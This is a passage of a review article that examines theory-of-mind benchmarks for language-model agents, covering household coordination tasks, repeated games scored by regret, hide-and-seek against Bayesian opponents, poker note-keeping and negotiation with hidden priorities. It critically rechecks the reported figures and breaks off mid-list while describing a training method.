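Their results also bear on transfer, because one of their players was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on ExploreToM-style questions. In replays of ten games recorded with human teams, this version intercepted an average of 4.0 codes as Carla, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary version. The scores varied enough between runs that the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the training helped.

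The version of *The Decrypto Benchmark* presented at ICML 2026 repeats the finding that reasoning models did worse than older ones on these tests. The models named here date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Who knows that the bowl is on the table

In Decrypto, a player's only actions are hints and guesses. EnactToM, which Juneja and colleagues published in May 2026, has 300 household tasks in which agents must move around, handle objects and decide whom to tell about them. Nearly all the tasks are for two or three agents. Every task keeps some agents out of certain rooms and limits how many messages they can send, and in 57% of the tasks they can message only certain partners. Each agent also receives private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs on.

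Juneja and colleagues write what the agents should know with an operator K, for "knows". K_Ben(bowl on table) is true if Ben has seen the bowl on the table or someone has told him that it is there. Suppose Ben is in a kitchen that Ana can't enter, and he can send her two messages. One of the goals is K_Ana(K_Ben(bowl on table)), meaning that Ana knows that Ben knows where the bowl is. They can reach it as follows:

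1. Ben puts the bowl on the table and sees it there, which makes K_Ben(bowl on table) true.
2. He uses one message to tell Ana where the bowl is, which makes K_Ana(bowl on table) true.
3. He uses the other to tell her that he knows this himself, which makes K_Ana(K_Ben(bowl on table)) true.

A person would probably infer the third step from the first message, but the formal version counts each piece of knowledge separately.

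Only the physical goals, such as the bowl being on the table, determine whether a team solves the task. The K statements do not count towards this. Juneja and colleagues turn them into questions and ask the agents at the end. For example, they ask Ana what Ben would report about the bowl. The physical goals measure functional theory of mind, and the questions measure literal theory of mind.

The control run, in which all the secrets are revealed, screens out tasks that agents fail because they can't find or carry things. Juneja and colleagues kept a task only if the model used for the check failed it normally but succeeded in the control run. Without the control run, 51% of the generated tasks would have been impossible even with full information.

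### Answering and acting

The table shows how often each model solved a task in a single attempt and how often it answered the belief questions correctly.

| Model | Standard tasks solved | Standard questions correct | Hard tasks solved | Hard questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
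| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

No model solved any hard task in all three attempts, but this headline result adds little to these low averages. Even DeepSeek v3.2, which solved the most hard tasks, succeeded in only 8.3% of attempts. If all the hard tasks were equally difficult for it, it would solve a given task three times in a row in about one of every 1,700 sets of three attempts. The same strict standard should apply to the questions, and the models averaged 16% on them when all three attempts had to be correct. The models did worse on the hard tasks than on the questions under both measures, scoring 5% against 45% on average and 0% against 16% under the strict standard.

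On the standard tasks, there was no average gap between acting and answering, though four of the seven models did better at acting. For Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, the difference was only a few attempts, and some of their runs were missing and counted as failures. The two Gemini models did better at acting by 12 and 15 points, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

The average success rate was 13 points lower on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, while the average score on the questions was 26 points higher. About two-thirds of the change in the gap therefore came from better answers, which no theory about failing to act on beliefs would predict. The questions attached to the hard tasks may have been easier, or models may have followed the required answer format more often, since they had to use exact names for objects and relations. DeepSeek v3.2's score of zero on the standard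 questions suggests a formatting problem.

The way Juneja and colleagues made the tasks also lowered the success rates. The control run removed tasks that the model being checked could solve normally. A coding agent wrote the tasks after seeing examples, and GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek v3.2 had failed 80% of the examples for the standard tasks and 90% of those for the hard ones. The hard tasks therefore show where these models were weak, but not how often they would fail in an ordinary household. The difficulty was not limited to the targeted models, because Gemini Pro's success rate also fell from 39.2% to 6.7%.

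The percentages fit 40 tasks in each group, not the 150 described in the paper. For example, one reported score is 37.5%, which would require 56.25 successes out of 150. The results date from May 2026 and may not hold for models released since then.

An agent answers the questions after the task is over, when it may have received messages that would have helped it earlier. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the agent knew the fact when it acted, and some of the gap may come from learning too late. Asking the same question just before each important action would show whether the agent did not yet know the fact or knew it but did not use it.

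### Five ways to fail

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 of them, or 93%, to problems with coordinating knowledge. They describe five types.

In seven of the 40 failures, an agent withheld a fact the others needed. In one of these tasks, each agent could send a single message. Only the first agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43, and it spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone. A second agent guessed cabinet 40 and sent a third agent to put the frame there.

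In eight failures, an agent left a partner uninformed. In one case, the agent opened a fridge on turn 3. On turn 19 it told the others about a bowl and a plate but did not mention the fridge, although one of them was supposed to know that it was open.

Half of the tasks give agents private goals as well as a shared one, and agents sometimes mishandled the private goals. In one case, the team had to leave a fridge open, but one agent's private goal was to have it closed. That agent announced that it would close the fridge, then did so. In another case, two agents revealed their conflicting goals in their first messages.

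One agent wasted its message. It knew which table a glass belonged on but could message only one partner. It tried to tell someone else where the glass belonged, which the rules blocked. It then used its message to tell the partner it could reach about a chest that needed closing.

An agent ignored what its partner could do when it twice asked the partner to put a bowl on the counter of a kitchen the partner couldn't enter.

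These examples make the benchmark more useful to a designer than a single score would. In several of them, an agent would need something like the belief graphs used in Hanabi, with an added record of who can reach whom and who can enter which room. It is less certain that better perspective-taking would have turned the failures into successes. Not reporting the fridge can't by itself have caused a failure, because only the physical goals count and the fridge was open. An agent that closes a fridge because its private goal requires it may also understand its partners well.

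Another experiment by Juneja and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to tell whom. Normally, the private facts could not include advice on coordination. When the researchers allowed such advice, for example to ask a certain partner to open the fridge and then tell another what was inside, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Deciding what to communicate was therefore an obstacle, but agents still failed more than half the time when the facts could include this advice.

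## Repeated games: forecasting an opponent and acting on the forecast

In a household task, an agent may learn what its partner knows too late to use it. Repeated games avoid this timing problem because researchers can ask the agent for a forecast in every round and work out the best response to it. Riemer and colleagues used this method to measure the gap between literal and functional theory of mind in rock-paper-scissors.

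### Regret

Their measure of functional theory of mind is regret, the amount by which a player's payoff falls short of what the best possible play against the same opponent would have earned:

regret = Σ over all rounds of (payoff from the best play − payoff the player received)

A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If Ben always plays rock, Ana can earn 1 point per round by always playing paper. If she ignores him and moves at random, she averages 0, so her regret is 1 point per round.

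Llama 2 70B correctly predicted an opponent of this kind 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.971 points per round, hardly better than random play. If it had acted on its forecasts, it would have won when they were correct and tied or lost when they were wrong. A tie scores 1 point less than a win and a loss scores 2 less, or 1.5 less on average, so its regret would have been 3.2% × 1.5 = 0.048 points per round. Over 100 rounds, it would have scored about 95 points instead of about 3.

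A simple learner that kept a table of what happened after each pair of moves had a regret of 0.083, so it earned about 92 points. It had to discover the payoffs by playing.

| Player | Correct forecasts | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
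| Llama 3 70B, reasoning step by step | 39.3% | 0.213 | 0.911 |
| Mistral Large 2, predicting before choosing | 94.6% | 0.126 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Playing each move a third of the time, at random, is the game's equilibrium strategy and averages 0 against any opponent, which could be a defence of Llama 2. Riemer and colleagues accept this argument for a world in which every agent plays optimally, but people and most artificial agents don't, and a player who always assumes they do misses the chance to win by exploiting their habits.

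They also propose checking whether a game is worth using as a test by playing the best reply to one opponent against another opponent chosen at random. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1. A player therefore has to adapt to do well. Yin and colleagues' scheduling task would do badly on this check, because a plan that ignored everyone's beliefs was nearly always best.

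### Where the forecast gets lost

Llama 3 70B did better than Llama 2, so the researchers could examine its remaining errors more closely. When they told it the opponent's next move, its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 if they also prompted it to maximise its points. The table-based learner still did better, even though it had to find out everything for itself.

Removing the payoffs from this second prompt lowered regret to 0.103, while removing the record of past rounds raised it to 1.275, which is worse than random. The prompt called the moves J, F and B, so the model couldn't rely on knowing that paper beats rock. The model seems to have repeated what had worked before and to have had trouble looking up the winning reply in the payoffs. This weakness is more ordinary than the three possible causes of the gap that van Duijn and colleagues list, because the model already had the right forecast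 and only needed to find the reply.

It also explains why asking for a prediction first was not enough here, although the same approach got GPT-4 to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. The prompt reduced Mixtral's regret from 0.881, when it simply answered the question, to 0.643. Mixtral's forecasts were right 92% of the time, and acting on them would have reduced regret to 0.119.

The forecasting scores also call for caution. Riemer and colleagues got the figures near 97% by showing the model a list of past rounds that broke off at "the other player chose Option" and checking which letter it assigned the highest probability. After dozens of lines with the same letter, a model can predict the next one by continuing the text. When they asked Mixtral an ordinary question about the other player's move, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. Part of the gap between forecasting and acting may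 therefore reflect the difference between completing a pattern and answering a question about it.

The last row of the table shows the opposite gap. DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, had slightly lower regret than the table-based learner but much less accurate forecasts. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling. One possible cause is their step-by-step forecasting prompt, which contains a question about what the other player chose, followed by an instruction to "choose the best action". A model that answered with its own best move would be scored as a poor forecaster. The distilled model also had the advantage of seeing the moves' real names.

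It did much worse against an opponent that always played the move that would have beaten the model's previous one. Such an opponent is completely predictable, but the model forecast it only 38.6% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and its regret was 0.906 compared with 0.224 for the table-based learner. This was a failure to forecast, so there was no good forecast for it to ignore. In the Battle of the Sexes, with a partner that copied its previous choice, it beat the learner by 0.045 to 0.468. (The paper also gives it a regret of 4.789 in the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, but with the listed payoffs a player can't lose much more than 3 points per round.)

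These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones play the game far better. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B play 300-round games against 15 bots. They compared the models with 411 people who had played the same bots. The leading models won more often than people did and could beat more complex bots.

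Wang and colleagues then used an automated search to find short programs that predict each player's choices. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained a more sophisticated model of the opponent than the best program for people. A program can match a player's choices without working the way the player does, so this is only indirect evidence of how Gemini makes its choices.

### Opponents with known beliefs

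A player can exploit every one of those bots by tracking patterns in past moves, without considering what the bot believes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) bases its test on opponents that do have beliefs, which the researchers can determine exactly. In this simple form of hide-and-seek, two players each choose one of two places. The seeker gains a point if they choose the same place and loses a point otherwise, and the hider's payoff is the reverse.

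Three of the opponents are ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents that update their beliefs by Bayesian rules. Three simpler opponents serve as controls, including one that repeats a move after a win and switches after a loss. In the main live tests, each model played 20 matches of 50 rounds in each role against each opponent. Match scores can range from −50 to +50, and a player who chooses moves by tossing a coin averages 0 against any opponent.

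Xie and colleagues score payoff, forecasts and beliefs separately. Payoff is the number of points won. The forecast score is the squared difference between the probability the model assigns to the opponent's next move and the true probability. The belief score applies the same measure to the model's estimate of what the opponent expects the model to do.

Suppose Ana is looking for Ben. Ben is 70% sure that she will look on the left, so he hides on the right with 80% probability. Ana thinks he is only 52% sure that she will look on the left, and that he will hide on the right with 55% probability. She looks on the right, which is the best choice, so her payoff is the same as if she had understood him perfectly. Yet her forecast error is (0.80 − 0.55)² = 0.0625 and her belief error is (0.70 − 0.52)² = 0.0324. With only two actions, any forecast on the correct side of 50% leads to the same move,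 so payoff can't show how well a player has understood its opponent.

### What improved play

Larger models did not do better against the ToM-2 opponent. Training helped more, as the average points per match show:

| Player facing the ToM-2 opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −4.9 | −11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −13.0 | −16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −13.5 | −14.4 |
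| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on examples of best replies | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained by reinforcement learning | +1.0 | +0.5 |

All three untrained models did worse than a coin toss. They failed to predict the opponent, while the opponent predicted them. The 72B model was not weak in general. In one role, it scored 48 in every match against the opponent that switches after a loss, because that opponent follows a rule visible in the history of play.

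More reasoning had no consistent effect. As a hider, GPT-OSS 20B scored −1.6, −3.0 and −2.3 at low, medium and high effort. Gemma 4 chose correctly in 31% of rounds without its thinking mode and in 48% with it, which corresponds to a rise from about −19 points to −1.8. This large improvement only brought the model up to the level of a coin toss, and the two runs also differed in software.

Xie and colleagues also tried a structured prompt, which asks for the opponent's likely strategy, its next move, the best reply and then the final choice. It raised GPT-5.4's score as a hider by 9.0 points per match (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). As a seeker, GPT-5.4 gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. Qwen2.5 32B's score fell by 27 to 32 points against the opponent that switches after a loss. Some of the older comparisons also differ in wording and software, but those differences probably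 don't explain a drop that large.

A model can fill in the written steps in order without each step following from the one before. In one set of matches, an untrained Qwen2.5 7B always made the move it had listed as best. As a hider, it listed the right reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 rounds, but as a seeker it did so in only 394. A seeker should go where it expects the hider to be, and the model usually went to the other place.

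Training on best replies improved play without producing good forecasts. Xie and colleagues gave models fixed records of earlier matches and asked for probabilities. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained with the structured format had a forecast error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50%. Its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were also worse than this baseline.

Rewarding consistency doesn't solve the problem either. After another round of reinforcement learning, the model's forecast, best reply and final move agreed with one another more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts were still less accurate than the constant answer, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078, and it lost about 4 points per match.

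Training directly on the true probabilities worked better, as long as the prompt described the opponent. With the opponent's type and settings in the prompt, Qwen2.5 7B's forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. On a new set of matches, removing that description raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving the description out of half the training examples lowered the error on prompts without a description from 0.049 to 0.034. Forecasts improved for ToM-1 and ToM-2 opponents but got worse for ToM-0 opponents.

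### Inferring a viewpoint and using one

To act well in this game by taking the opponent's perspective, a model has to go through several steps:

history of play → what the opponent expects → what the opponent will do → best reply

A low payoff doesn't show which step failed. Xie and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.4 the correct result of the first step, estimating what the opponent expects, and measured how well it carried out the rest. They used 54 decisions from six recorded matches. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 cases (66.7%) when given its own earlier estimate, and in 52 (96.3%) when given the opponent's true belief. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

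Giving GPT-5.4 the true belief helped, so it could use a belief, and most of the 18 mistakes must have come from inferring the belief badly. Llama 3 had the opposite problem, since it knew the opponent's next move and still had trouble responding to it.

Xie and colleagues also supplied beliefs taken from other matches, and the results rule out the possibility that any belief in the prompt would have had this effect. With true beliefs, expected regret was 0.296 points per decision lower than with these shuffled beliefs and 0.187 lower than with GPT-5.4's own estimates. The model's estimates therefore reduced regret by about 0.11 points compared with shuffled beliefs, a little over a third of the reduction from true beliefs.

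Asking GPT-5.4 to write down what the opponent expected didn't reliably improve its forecasts. Across 24 other matches, its forecast error was 0.064 when it gave only a forecast and 0.059 when it first had to state the opponent's belief, a difference that could easily be chance. Its stated beliefs had an error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have had by always answering 50%. Having it keep its earlier answers as a memory didn't reliably help either.

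GPT-5.4 had trouble working out from the moves alone what kind of learner it was facing. The matches contained enough information, since a predictor that Xie and colleagues had trained on other matches reached a forecast error of 0.019 from the same histories. GPT-5.4 could also do the arithmetic. When it received the opponent's exact rules for updating its beliefs, its forecasts were within 0.001 of the truth in 52 of 54 cases.

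However, using a belief is unusually easy in this game. If Ben is hiding and expects Ana to look on the left, he will tend to hide on the right, so she should look there. In the household tasks of Juneja and colleagues, an agent must also decide whom to tell and when. The decisions in this game also came from recorded matches, so the opponent could not react to better play. Supplying true beliefs in live matches would show whether the advantage lasts when the opponent can react.

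### Scoring guesses by what they predict

An agent could improve the inference step by making several guesses about its opponent and keeping the ones that turn out to predict well. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built such an agent on GPT-4. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, players walk around a grid, collect resources that stand for the three moves, and then challenge each other. After each challenge, the agent goes through five steps:

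1. It works out what the opponent played from its own resources and the points it received.
2. It checks which of its earlier hypotheses had predicted this, and updates their scores.
3. It writes a new hypothesis about the opponent's strategy in plain language, after rereading the history and the best hypotheses so far.
4. It predicts the opponent's next move from each of its top five hypotheses and from the new one.
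5. It picks the move that beats the prediction of the best hypothesis, or of the newest one if none has proved itself yet.

A separate part of the agent turns this plan into movements on the grid. The score V of a hypothesis changes according to

V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

where r is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. Once V reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as validated, relies on it alone and stops writing new ones. If Ana starts the hypothesis "Ben always plays rock" at 0, four correct predictions in a row take it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One wrong prediction then drops it to 0.23, and she starts looking for alternatives again. Even a hypothesis with a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.4 after a single miss. This makes the agent quick to notice that an opponent has changed strategy, but also quick to doubt a good hypothesis about an opponent who occasionally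 acts at random.

Cross and colleagues tested it in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. They compared it with three other agents built on GPT-4 (Reflexion, ReAct and PlanReAct) and with OPRE, a reinforcement learning agent trained over very many games. The table gives the average across each game's scenarios, with five runs per scenario.

| Game | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | ReAct | PlanReAct | OPRE |
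|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, two players (9 scenarios) | 44.9 | 16.7 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, eight players (8 scenarios) | 14.3 | 2.7 | −1.9 | −2.2 | 0.3 |
| Cooking with a partner (3 scenarios) | 518 | 365 | 288 | 384 | 40 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (10 scenarios) | 40.8 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 37.8 | 48.8 |

PlanReAct is the most useful comparison because it also makes a plan and carries it out, but without generating and testing hypotheses about other agents. Against an opponent that always played rock, Hypothetical Minds scored 50.5 and PlanReAct 15.6. Against one that always countered the agent's previous move, the scores were 23.2 and 21.1, with standard errors of about 5, so the hypotheses made no clear difference there.

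The comparison is less controlled in the cooking game, because Hypothetical Minds also had a component that detected when a plan had changed nothing, such as trying to pick up a tomato while holding a dish. PlanReAct had no such component, and Cross and colleagues report that the rival agents kept trying to add tomatoes to full pots. Hypothetical Minds' lead over the next-best agent was large with a skilled partner (628 against 403) and small with a partner who did nothing (427 against 398). This is consistent with partner modelling having helped, since there is little to model in a partner who never moves.

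OPRE had the highest score in eight of the ten Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. Simple fixed policies do well in this game, and OPRE also collected resources more efficiently than the GPT-4 agent, which often walked past nearby ones. Hypothetical Minds outscored OPRE against tit-for-tat, 52.5 points to 37.4, because it kept cooperating and forgave occasional defections. It also outscored OPRE against an opponent that cooperated only after being punished for defecting.

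Cross and colleagues used the two-player rock-paper-scissors game for their ablations:

- Asking for the opponent's strategy and the agent's plan in separate prompts worked better than asking for everything at once.
- Scoring hypotheses and keeping the good ones brought a further gain. Most of it came from keeping any old hypotheses at all, and keeping more than three added little.
- Showing the agent its best hypotheses when it wrote a new one helped most against the opponent that countered its previous move.
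- A version that scored and refined its ideas, but without the prompts about the other player's mind, did very well against adaptive opponents and poorly against fixed ones.

The last result complicates the case for theory of mind because explicit reasoning about the opponent mattered most when the opponent was simplest. A tally of past moves would have been enough against someone who always plays rock. Cross and colleagues did not compare their method with a tally or a table-based learner, so the scores show that GPT-4 played better with this scaffolding, but not that it played better than a method that doesn't model minds. The method also needed a capable model, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B did significantly worse with it. An episode of 1,000 steps with GPT-4 cost about $10 and took 45 minutes.

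The general approach has theoretical support. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) analyses agents that choose among hypotheses about the opponent by Thompson sampling, the method mentioned earlier with the tiger problem. Under certain assumptions, such agents eventually learn to best-respond to the play they encounter, and their own play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee applies to infinitely repeated games, so it doesn't cover how well an agent will do in the first 50 rounds.

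### Keeping notes at the poker table

All these methods depend on a record of earlier rounds. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) tested what a lasting memory contributes in Texas Hold'em poker. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands per session. The sessions differed in whether the agents could keep notes in a file between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy. Lin and Hou ran five sessions for each of the four combinations, which gave them 20 sessions and about 6,000 observations of one agent playing one hand.

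Agents with memory soon wrote notes about their opponents, starting with labels such as "aggressive player". Within about 15 hands they were making conditional predictions, and some later noted how an opponent had adapted to them. Lin and Hou rated the notes on a scale from 0 to 5. Strategy advice made almost no difference to agents with memory, which reached an average level of 3.0 per session with it and 2.8 without it. Agents without memory stayed at 0 in every session.

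Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour that resembles theory of mind. But the ratings are based on the agents' notes, and the agents without memory were told not to write files. Those agents therefore scored 0, though they may still have reasoned about their opponents during play. Lin and Hou acknowledge that the instructions were unequal. The modelling was also not entirely spontaneous, since even the prompt without strategy advice told agents to track their opponents.

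Of the 56 labels in the notes, 31 matched the direction in which the opponent actually differed from the others at the table, about what chance would produce. However, stronger wording tended to go with larger actual differences (a correlation of 0.36), so the notes contained some information.

Agents with memory and strategy advice followed a standard chart of cautious opening moves 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those with advice only. Lin and Hou interpret the difference as agents exploiting particular opponents. However, the chart was designed for larger tables and is too cautious for three players, so departing from it isn't necessarily a response to a particular opponent.

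The study also can't show that memory helped an agent win, because within a session either all three agents had memory or none did, and whatever one won, another lost. Lin and Hou instead compare the final gap between the richest and poorest player, which averaged 45,246 chips with memory and advice and 22,535 with advice only. With five sessions in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The first figure is also larger than the 30,000 chips the three players started with in total, and they mention no way of buying more.

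Unlike the hypotheses in Hypothetical Minds, the poker agents' notes also had no scores that fell when predictions failed. An agent could keep believing that an opponent "folds to aggression" without ever counting how often that opponent folded. Seating one agent with memory at a table with two that have none would show whether notes help an agent win chips, and adding a fourth agent with scored notes would show whether checking them makes a difference.

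## Negotiating with hidden priorities

Both sides can gain from a negotiation, unlike in poker, but often only if each finds out what the other cares about. The simulated chip traders of 2022 could see one another's goals, while negotiators usually have to infer them from offers and statements. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models do this. The researchers built negotiations in which they knew both sides' priorities exactly and could score every possible deal.

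### Two private tables

Each negotiation concerns a job offer or a supplier contract. The two sides must settle five issues, each at one of five levels. Each side has a private table that divides 100 points among the issues. Suppose Ana is discussing a job with Ben, who wants to hire her. The points below are invented, but the kinds of issue come from the study.

| Issue | Ana wants | Ben wants | Most Ana can get | Most Ben can get |
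|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | High | Low | 40 | 10 |
| Days in the office | Few | Many | 10 | 40 |
| Bonus | High | Low | 24 | 24 |
| Start date | Early | Early | 20 | 20 |
| Parking | Free | Paid | 6 | 6 |

If Ana and Ben settle every issue at the middle level, each gets 50 points. Both want an early start, so agreeing on one gives each another 10. If Ana then gives Ben all the office days he wants, she loses 5 points and he gains 20. If he gives her the top salary in return, he loses 5 and she gains 20. Each then has 75 points, and their total has risen from 100 to 150.

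This last deal is Pareto efficient, meaning no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Five issues with five levels each allow 5^5 = 3,125 deals, so Li and colleagues could check them all. Each side was also meant to refuse any deal that gave it fewer than 30 points.

### Deals no better than random ones

In a study by Li and colleagues, models from two unnamed families held 160 negotiations. The agents' instructions required them to describe their priorities truthfully in half of the negotiations and let them misrepresent their priorities in the rest. They reached agreement in 96.2% of all negotiations, after about six turns on average.

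To judge the deals, Li and colleagues averaged over every deal that both sides would have accepted. This baseline shows what the two sides could expect if they picked an acceptable deal at random. (It has no agreement rate to compare, because it contains only acceptable deals.)

| Measure | The models' deals | A random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Missed the best level on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing | 76.6% | 75.2% |
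| Share of the possible joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be chance. The models saved only about 15% of the joint value that a random deal loses.

Pareto efficiency is a strict standard. If Ana and Ben reached their best deal but set the start date one level too late, they would keep 140 of the 150 points, and the deal would still count as inefficient. The 0.7% therefore makes the models look worse than the lost value does. Missing the shared interest is harder to excuse, because neither side has to give anything up to get it right. Deception explains little of the loss, which was 19.5% when agents had to be truthful and 21.6% when they could mislead, and that difference could be chance.

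### One transcript, different readers

Li and colleagues then had a language model read the fixed transcripts and report each partner's priorities. In the role of one of the negotiators, the model identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimates of the partner's minimum were off by 22.9 points on average. Its stated confidence barely differed between right answers about the top priority (0.54 on average) and wrong ones (0.52).

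A test for egocentric projection had the model read the same transcript as an outsider with its own point table, and only this table changed. The model identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own interests matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. A reader that relied only on the transcript would have given the same answers both times.

A simple model shows how projection can look like insight. Suppose the reader falls back on its own top priority in a fraction q of cases, and otherwise judges from the transcript with accuracy r. If its table matches the partner's, every fallback happens to be right. If its table is reversed, every fallback is wrong:

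- matching table: q + (1 − q) × r = 0.666
- reversed table: (1 − q) × r = 0.516

Subtracting gives q = 0.15, so r is about 0.61. The reader understands the partner equally well in both cases, but its score is 15 points higher when the two are alike. Players that predict others by running their own policy also benefit when their partners are like them. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of theory of mind report results separately for partners with similar and opposed preferences.

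One's own preferences can be evidence about a stranger's if people in the same position tend to want the same things. In this experiment, the reader's preferences were not evidence about the stranger's because the researchers chose the reader's table. The reader could not tell this from the table.

Other irrelevant changes mattered less. Rewriting the partner's messages in a firmer or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change accuracy, though the model estimated a senior partner's minimum about one point higher.

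Projection does not explain why the models missed the interest they shared, because the reader recognised that issue about as often with a matching table (34.1%) as with a reversed one (35.3%). Projecting priorities and assuming conflict are different mistakes, but together they can make a negotiator miss a good trade. If Ana believes that Ben also cares most about salary and wants it low, she will expect him to reject a trade of top pay for office days, so she has no reason to propose it.

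### Predicting what the partner believes

Li and colleagues also asked the model a second-order question, such as what Ben thinks matters most to Ana. They compared the answer it gave as Ana with what it said mattered most to her when it read as Ben. The two matched 72.5% of the time, although the answers it gave as Ben about Ana were correct only 51.2% of the time.

If the model had always assumed that Ben could see Ana's true priority, its answers would have matched Ben's belief only when he was right, which was 51.2% of the time. It correctly predicted a mistaken belief in at least 21.3% of cases, so it did more than assume that others can see one's priorities.

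The model may still have predicted Ben's impression of Ana without thinking about Ben. The same model answered both questions from the same transcript, so it could have given matching answers by picking the issue Ana seemed to care about most each time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents track the conversation better than they track what the speaker is thinking, which fits this explanation. But the two tasks behind the percentages also differ in difficulty. Ben's impression of Ana comes from a transcript that both can read, while her real priorities may barely show in it. Without a score for an ideal reader, it is unclear how many of the first-order mistakes were avoidable.

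Using a second model as the reader would help answer this question and check the projection result, which also relies on one reader, though the projection effect appeared for both model families in both seats, ranging from 13.8 to 17.5 points. The study covers only one kind of two-party negotiation, and Li and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The projection effect is large enough to remain significant after a correction, but the effect of tone might not be.

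### Anchoring and imagined conflict in people

People also project their own views onto others. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) argue in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people estimate another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting in steps until the estimate seems plausible. They tend to stop too early, which leaves the estimate too close to their own view.

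In one experiment, students tasted Coke and Pepsi knowing which was which, then estimated how many uninformed tasters could tell them apart. In a pilot test, 50% of uninformed tasters had got it right. The students' average estimate was 64.8%, but 54.4% when the most accurate guess could win a prize.

In another experiment, participants learned from the background to a phone message whether the speaker was being sarcastic, then predicted whether a listener without that background would hear sarcasm. When they had to answer within three seconds, participants who knew the message was sarcastic predicted that the listener would notice 66% of the time. With no time limit, they predicted 50% and showed no significant bias.

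Another experiment tested the claim about stopping early. One group estimated how many readers would take an ambiguous email as sincere, and another group gave the lowest and highest figures they found plausible. When participants knew the email was sincere, the average estimate was 78%, at the top of the plausible range of 64% to 78%.

Time and effort therefore reduce projection in people. Li and colleagues did not vary how long their reader could reason, so their results show that the reader projected, but not whether it adjusted from its own view as people do.

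The models' other mistake also has a human counterpart. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many never noticed interests that were fully compatible. Those who perceived the other side accurately did better, especially if they did so early. Thompson and Hastie also found that seeing the negotiation as a fixed sum to divide was unrelated to overlooking a compatible issue, much as projection and missed shared interests seem to be unrelated in the models.

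In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments and reported that people sometimes settle for a deal that is worse for both sides even when they know their interests are compatible.

In *They saw a negotiation* (Thompson, 1995), neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests. Li and colleagues' reader model showed no such advantage as an outsider, recognising the compatible issue 35.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% as a negotiator. The outsiders in that study had stakes of their own, however, so they were not neutral in Thompson's sense.

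### Training agents to write down hypotheses

*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Before each conversational turn, its agents write down hypotheses about both participants' mental states. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. If the agent that wants to keep it writes that its friend is cold and uncomfortable, it may suggest taking turns.

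Hwang and colleagues trained the agents on hypotheses that had led to good conversations:

1. Take the opening of a conversation and have the model write two sets of hypotheses about the participants' beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions or knowledge.
2. Have it write two possible replies for each set.
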